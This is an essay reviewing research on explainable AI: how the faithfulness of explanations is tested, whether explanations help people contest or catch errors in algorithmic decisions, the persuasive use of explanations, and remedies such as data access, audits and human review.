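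Another test, ROAD, fills deleted areas with estimated values instead of retraining the model. Its developers noticed that the shape of a deleted area can reveal the answer. For example, blanking out a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Realistic filling has a different weakness, which *Back to the Baseline* illustrates with a classifier that recognises wolves only by the snow behind them. If a program realistically fills in the deleted background, it will paint more snow, and the classifier's answer won't change. The replacement should remove the information and still look natural, but what looks natural often depends on the information the tester wants to remove.

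With tabular data, testers can delete related features together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a credit card's balance, its limit and the percentage in use as one block, because changing one without the others would describe an applicant who could not exist. Nair and colleagues group strongly correlated characteristics because the model is unreliable for combinations outside its data. Grouping makes the test safer but less specific. For post A, testers would delete the link and the new account together and find a difference of 4 points, but they would not know which of the two the model had used.

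### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can also check explanations, and the tests themselves, on models whose reasons they know in advance. *A Reusable Model-agnostic Framework for Faithfully Explainable Recommendation and System Scrutability* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses recommenders that supply their own reasons. One of them, A2CF, estimates how much a user cares about aspects such as price or durability and how good each product is on each aspect. Xu and colleagues hid these reasons, trained a second, simpler model to imitate the recommender's rankings, and compared the five aspects that mattered most to each model.

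They built a strict version of the second model, which uses only aspects that reviews connect with both the user and the product, and a loose version, which can use any aspect. They also trained both versions on users' past choices instead of A2CF's rankings. For products that had been bad recommendations, they also deleted the aspect the explanation named first and measured how far each product fell in A2CF's ranking. The table gives the results for electronics, with 3,253 products and 200 aspects.

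| Explanation model | Share of A2CF's top five aspects found | Average fall after deletion, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, trained on A2CF's rankings | 0.369 | 1,411 |
| Loose, trained on A2CF's rankings | 0.153 | 46 |
| Strict, trained on past choices | 0.147 | 458 |
| Loose, trained on past choices | 0.064 | 3 |

Random guessing found a share of 0.026, so imitating the recommender clearly helps, but even the best explanations found fewer than two of the five aspects on average. The tests are also only loosely connected. The explanations in the two middle rows overlap with A2CF's reasons about equally, yet deleting the aspect they name moves a product ten times as far in one row as in the other.

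The method needs a recommender that gives its own reasons and an explanation model that uses the same inputs. Xu and colleagues say there is no established way to measure overlap when a recommender works only from past interactions. A2CF's list may also be incomplete, since a neural network combines its estimates before they become a score.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, checked the tests on a model whose reasons were known. They generated 52,000 pictures of circles, squares and crosses on a black background and trained a decision tree to predict a number that depended on how many of each shape there were. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of checks, each on one pixel. To explain a prediction, they took the pixels on the path through the tree and weighted them by a standard measure of how useful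 each check is. They regarded this explanation as perfect, so a good test should give it a perfect score.

None of the four tests gave a perfect average score. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 and a similar test 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and a third test, which disturbs regions of the picture, averaged 0.22. Infidelity, which should have been 0, averaged 6 and reached 481 for one picture. In a repeat of the experiment with textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels creates stranger pictures, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and average infidelity rose to about 86 million.

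The second experiment is strong evidence that unnatural inputs can distort these tests. The first is weaker, because its explanation is perfect only under a chosen definition. The pixels on the path do guarantee the prediction, since changing the others has no effect while these keep their values, so that set of pixels would pass a sufficiency test perfectly. But the usefulness of a question during training needn't equal the change in the output from blacking out its pixel, which is what faithfulness correlation and infidelity measure. The third test averages the fall in the output, and it's unclear why a correct explanation should produce an average fall of exactly 1 when no label in these data exceeds 11/12.

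Post A has the same limitation as a test case, because two attributions are defensible even though we know its rule completely. A known rule determines the correct attribution only if the features act independently. For the plain sum $10-4L-3R-2.5D$, the shares 4, 3 and 2.5 have zero infidelity whichever features the tester deletes, so a method or test that gets this case wrong is faulty. Getting it right is weaker evidence that the method or test works on large ranking models, because those models have many interactions between features and nobody has built known reasons into them.

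### Unreliable tests, or unspecified ones

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current measures of faithfulness are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also describe a case where tests that delete features fail. Some classifiers put every input they don't recognise in one catch-all class. Deleting features from an input already in that class leaves it there, so the test indicates that no feature mattered. Shanklin and colleagues quote the conclusion about unreliability and reply that a test can give a definite answer once its users have justified its comparisons and its standard for a particular purpose.

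The pessimists are right about the most common use of these measures, which is to compare explanation methods by a single score and call the best-scoring one faithful. The score depends on how good the explanation is, what the tester chooses to delete, and how the model responds to unusual inputs, and a reader can't separate these effects.

The reply is right about narrow claims. "Without its link, A would rank above B" specifies one change and one result, so a single run of the model can check it. To find out whether reports ever affect A's place, an auditor can compare A's place with and without the report for every combination of the other features. Neither test needs a general measure of faithfulness. The same approach works for a reason written by a language model, but only after someone has turned it into a definite claim. For example, "The post looks like spam" can't be tested until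 someone specifies which change would make it stop looking like spam.

Even when the purpose is specified, a clear test can depend on unnatural inputs. In the credit example, the purpose supported using a reference near the cutoff, but it did not determine which of two such references to use or how to treat interactions. Specifying the purpose also leaves room for manipulation. A platform that preferred to blame the report and the near-duplicate text could publish their comprehensiveness of 5.5, which is higher than the 4 for the link and the new account, without mentioning that deleting only the report or only the near-duplicate text leaves A below B. To prevent this, a regulator could require the platform to state what its explanations claim, and how it will test them, before it sees which explanation does best.

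## Whether the person affected can use the rationale

Suppose the platform tells A's author that the post would rank above B without its link. This is true, and when the author deletes the link, the post moves up. But the author's account is five years old, and the platform had mistakenly recorded it as new. With the correct age, A would have scored 4.5 and ranked above B even with the link. The explanation was faithful and the author could act on it, but the author gave up the link because of the platform's error.

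*Recourse* means changing one's situation to get a better result next time. *Contestability* means being able to challenge a decision as mistaken, such as when the data were wrong or the model misjudged the case. The advice "remove the link" gives A's author good recourse but doesn't help them contest the ranking. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. For example, only one of the smallest changes that would lift post A above B, making the account older, would prompt the author to check the account's recorded age.

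### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everybody wants the most informative explanation, as when a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has a motive to give one that nobody can contest.

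The bank can usually choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On breast tumour data, one model allowed many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another with a similarly low error rate allowed none.

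The platform has the same freedom with post A. If it faces complaints about holding back newcomers, it can use a new account as the baseline for the Shapley shares. The account's age then gets a share of zero, and every published number is still correct. In general, a provider can select the explanation that looks most harmless, and a recipient who sees only that one can't tell that it was selected for this reason. Even a rule that fixed the method and the baseline would leave the provider free to choose the model.

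The recipient also cannot judge from an explanation whether the model is any good. In another test on the tumour data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who wants to check explanations must be able to query the model, and can then ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This is convincing for a regulator, who could compare thousands of posts from new and old accounts, but it doesn't help A's author, who has only the explanation. The conflict of interest also varies in strength. Bordt and colleagues note that people have more reason to be accurate when they expect to explain themselves to the same person again. A platform whose authors post every day and compare results may be under more pressure to explain accurately than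 a bank that refuses somebody once.

### What would show that a decision was wrong

Even an honest provider could leave the recipient without grounds to challenge the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a result of this kind for three popular explanation methods.

They judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will. It therefore accepts some risk, and should approve an applicant with features $x$ if their true probability of repaying, $p(x)$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It actually approves if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$, where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of $p$ and $\tilde x$ is the features the bank has on record. Either the estimate or the record may be wrong. To overturn a refusal on these grounds, the applicant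 has to show that the two rules give different results in their case.

Many legal scholars have hoped that people could do this by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that common sense is correct and examine what follows.

If two very similar applicants should get the same decision and a counterfactual shows that the model treats them differently, the model must be wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about the one who complains. In one example, each applicant has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, the true probability of repaying equals $x$, and the correct threshold for approval is 0.5. The model wrongly approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. The model is inconsistent, but its mistake is approving people at 0.26, and it was right to refuse this applicant.

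LIME supports a weaker conclusion. If a higher income should never hurt an applicant, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient, then the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near that applicant. This follows only if LIME varies the features independently and stays close to the applicant, and if its formula fits the model well. Even then, the error may be too small to change any decision.

The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in nearby cases, much like a probabilistic sufficient reason. If those conditions lead to refusal, the applicant may know of facts that ought to guarantee approval. If both the conditions and the facts hold in enough nearby cases, the model must decide some of those cases wrongly, though again the applicant's own case may not be one of them.

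Freiesleben and colleagues proved this for three methods and three rules of thumb, and expect it to hold more widely. They also describe three kinds of evidence that can do better.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 30 of them approve the applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong. In general,

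$$P(\hat d\neq d)\ \ge\ \min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\},$$

where $d$ is the right decision, $\hat d$ is the model's, 1 means approval, and the probabilities run over the models that the procedure could have produced. The features on record must be correct. The bound measures how unreliable the procedure is for this applicant. It doesn't give the probability that this particular refusal was wrong, because it holds equally if the 70 models that refused were right. It is a good reason to look at the case again, but a weak one for reversing it automatically.

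Wrong data are stronger evidence. If the applicant proves the correct features and the model decides differently on them, the refusal was a mistake, provided the model itself is right. A bank that relies on the model can hardly dispute that condition. Post A's author could use this argument, since the platform's model gives the post 4.5 points with the account's true age. The equally good model that penalises any link would still give it 0.5, so the rerun has to use the model that made the decision.

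Finally, a person can bring facts that the model did not use. A student whom a program flags for cheating can produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that making the best use of additional information does not increase the average error rate. But the school has no model that takes drafts as input, so the student has to persuade somebody. This evidence is the hardest to process, but it bears most directly on whether the student cheated.

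They accept that this would burden companies, which would have to train extra models, might reveal trade secrets and would have to read what people send in. They also set aside objections to the decision maker's aims, so an author who thinks no platform should count an account's age would still need to argue about justification.

The result applies to a ranking only if some fact makes the order right or wrong. An employer can say that the person who would do the job better should come first. A feed that ranks by predicted reactions is wrong to put B above A only if this viewer would have responded better to A, and A's author knows nothing about this viewer.

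### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments give little support to the idea that explanations help people notice errors in a model's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, deciding from a short profile whether somebody earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written reason for it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

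The reasons had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), and the type of explanation accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. The type of explanation did affect how often people followed the model, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation (p = 0.03). People followed the model significantly more often with neutral reasons than with predictions alone. In an analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance, much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

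*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the explanations may have done slight harm or slight good. They raised the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

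A fact-checking experiment had a more encouraging result. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations quoting the relevant evidence did not make people follow wrong advice more often, perhaps because readers could check the quotations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that people found the explanations helpful. But the explanations did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice (p = 0.31).

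One cause may be that people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to the researchers' assumption, participants did not read every explanation in detail. The form of the explanation matters too. In an online experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved people's understanding of a model more than any other type tested. Counterfactuals that gave a single value, such as "an income of £45,000", had no demonstrable advantage over no explanation.

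These results may underestimate how well A's author could use a reason. Marusich's participants judged strangers, so they could compare the reason only with the profile. The author knows how old the account is and would immediately spot a notice that wrongly described it as new. An explanation that names the recorded facts could therefore help the author find errors that an outsider would miss.

### Reasons that persuade

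Platforms also write reasons to get people to accept a recommendation. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two randomised experiments with 529 people in total, who chose among instant coffees or hotels that matched their stated preferences. Only the text beside each item varied. People chose sustainable options about as often when the text gave plain facts about sustainability as when it didn't mention sustainability. When the text framed the same facts more persuasively, 69 percent chose a sustainable option, and when it referred to what other customers choose, 67 percent did. People were no less satisfied with their choices.

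The purpose here was benign, and buyers who care about the environment may well have made better choices. But the texts worked whether or not sustainability had influenced the recommendation. A shop could presumably use the same techniques to promote whatever it most wanted to sell.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested something close to this. The researchers picked books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsorship carried no information about quality. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people in the two experiments (2,012 participants) chose the sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they used a conventional search page. People could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The share who kept it was not significantly lower after persuasion, so the experiments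 don't show that persuasion made people's choices worse or better.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Some people evidently wanted to know the real reason for the recommendation, and valued the book less once they knew it.

People can also appreciate explanations that leave out the main reason. *JobMatchAI* (2026) reports a pilot study of a system that ranks jobs, in which 20 users named the explanations among the system's most valuable features. An audit of 95 explanations found that only 67 mentioned the factor that contributed most to the match.

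### One explanation, several readings

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads more into it than it contains. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw SHAP shares, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied.

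The participants mostly understood what each explanation directly showed, but they also used it to answer questions it couldn't answer. Four thought a feature with a negative share should be increased. Seven thought the features in the smallest counterfactual were the most important for the original score. A's author would make the same mistake by concluding from "remove the link" that the link had lowered the score more than the report had, although the report has the larger share when measured from an old account. Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these misreadings, and some people took agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read both correctly.

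Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with either SHAP shares or the curves. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the explanation and a short note recognised 28.7 percent of these six questions when shown the shares and 16.4 percent when shown the curves. Two other groups first practised with a chatbot. The chatbot told both groups when a question went beyond the explanation, and it gave one of them another explanation that did answer the question. The table gives the percentage of all ten questions answered correctly.

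| Help before the test | SHAP shares | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 49.3 | 40.1 |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 61.5 | 49.2 |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable second explanation | 76.0 | 72.0 |

People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they seem to have learned something about the explanations, not simply to answer "cannot tell" more often. But they had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions first, which few people will do after a refusal.

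People can also misread a counterfactual by assuming that it will stay valid over time. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a rejected applicant assumes that the bank's advice will still hold when she is two years older, but in a complex model it may not.

Readers also differ in which order of explanation they find easiest to understand. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), 63.1 percent of readers gave the top rating for comprehension when the explanation followed their own way of interpreting recommendations, compared with 32.8 to 44.3 percent for other orders. Readers given a matching order were no more likely to accept the recommendation. Readers rated their own comprehension, and people who feel that they understand may still be wrong.

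People also disagree about which advice is best. In a 20-person pilot, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that participants preferred the counterfactual closest to the original input in only 64 percent of cases.

### Contesting a decision without relying on an explanation

An applicant who hears that her credit history is insufficient can't check whether the lender has the right history, or whether it treated similar applicants the same way. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls this "explanation without evidence" and argues that people also need access to evidence, clear standards, somewhere to bring a complaint, and effective remedies.

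Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) details what this could mean for drivers and couriers who work through apps. The London charity wants platforms to keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, give specific reasons with each decision, and let workers' representatives test the systems.

In one of its examples, an app locks a driver out because his photograph doesn't match the one on file. He should learn which algorithm compared the photographs, the match score it gave, the score the app requires, and the scores of his earlier photographs. He should also be able to get an immediate review by a person or prove his identity in another way. These remedies cover more than an explanation would. If he usually scores 95 percent and today scores 60, the new photograph may be bad, and an identity card would prove who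 he is whatever the score.

The charity contrasts this with an example of poor practice. A fraud detector rates a driver as high-risk after seven failed trips. He gets a text message saying that he is above the local threshold and what percentage of workers are in the same category. The message gives him a true reason, but he can't contest it without knowing which trips counted and why they failed.

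Access to the data is probably the easiest remedy to provide, and it addresses errors that explanations often miss. It suits workers, borrowers and job applicants, whose own records largely determine the result, better than authors on X. A post's score depends on the viewer's history, which the platform can't show the author without violating the viewer's privacy.

Rerunning the model with corrected data shows whether an error mattered. For a ranking, the platform must also have stored the rivals' scores from the time of the decision. Suppose a wrong account age put A below B, which then scored 4. With the correct age, A scores 4.5 and would have ranked above B. But if B's score has risen to 5 since A's author complained, a rerun against today's B would wrongly suggest that the error made no difference.

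Outside audits can find patterns that no single person could notice, such as an algorithm giving fewer jobs to drivers in certain districts. Privacy International suggests a test version of the matching system in which drivers' representatives can simulate passengers' requests and compare the three latest releases. This follows the advice of Bordt and colleagues to test the system directly, and it means the company doesn't choose the questions. But the test version must behave like the real one, and the auditors need time and staff. Audits also seldom establish whether a particular driver deserved his suspension.

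Of these remedies, only human review can take account of a courier's doctor's note or a student's drafts, but it depends on the person knowing that there is something to review. ICO's *transparency and safeguards*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes a case in which an employer's privacy policy listed the right to contest a decision but said only that screening "may be automated". The candidate got no further information before or after the decision.

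Reviewers may also defer to the model. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not overrule about 60 percent of the wrong advice, and a reviewer with a few minutes per case may do no better. Privacy International wants companies to publish how many reviewers they have, how they train them and how long reviews take. A sample entry in its register also states that reviewers overturned 10 percent of decisions. That figure could mean that the algorithm is usually right or that reviewers usually defer to it. Companies could find out which by giving reviewers some cases with known errors, or by having them judge a case before they see the algorithm's result.

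Platforms could offer human review for suspensions, refused loans and rejected job applications, though no platform could offer it for every low position in a feed. Specific reasons would make those reviews more useful. A courier who learns only that customers complained about him can do little more than deny it. If the notice gives the date and time of each complaint, as Privacy International recommends, he may be able to prove that he wasn't working then.
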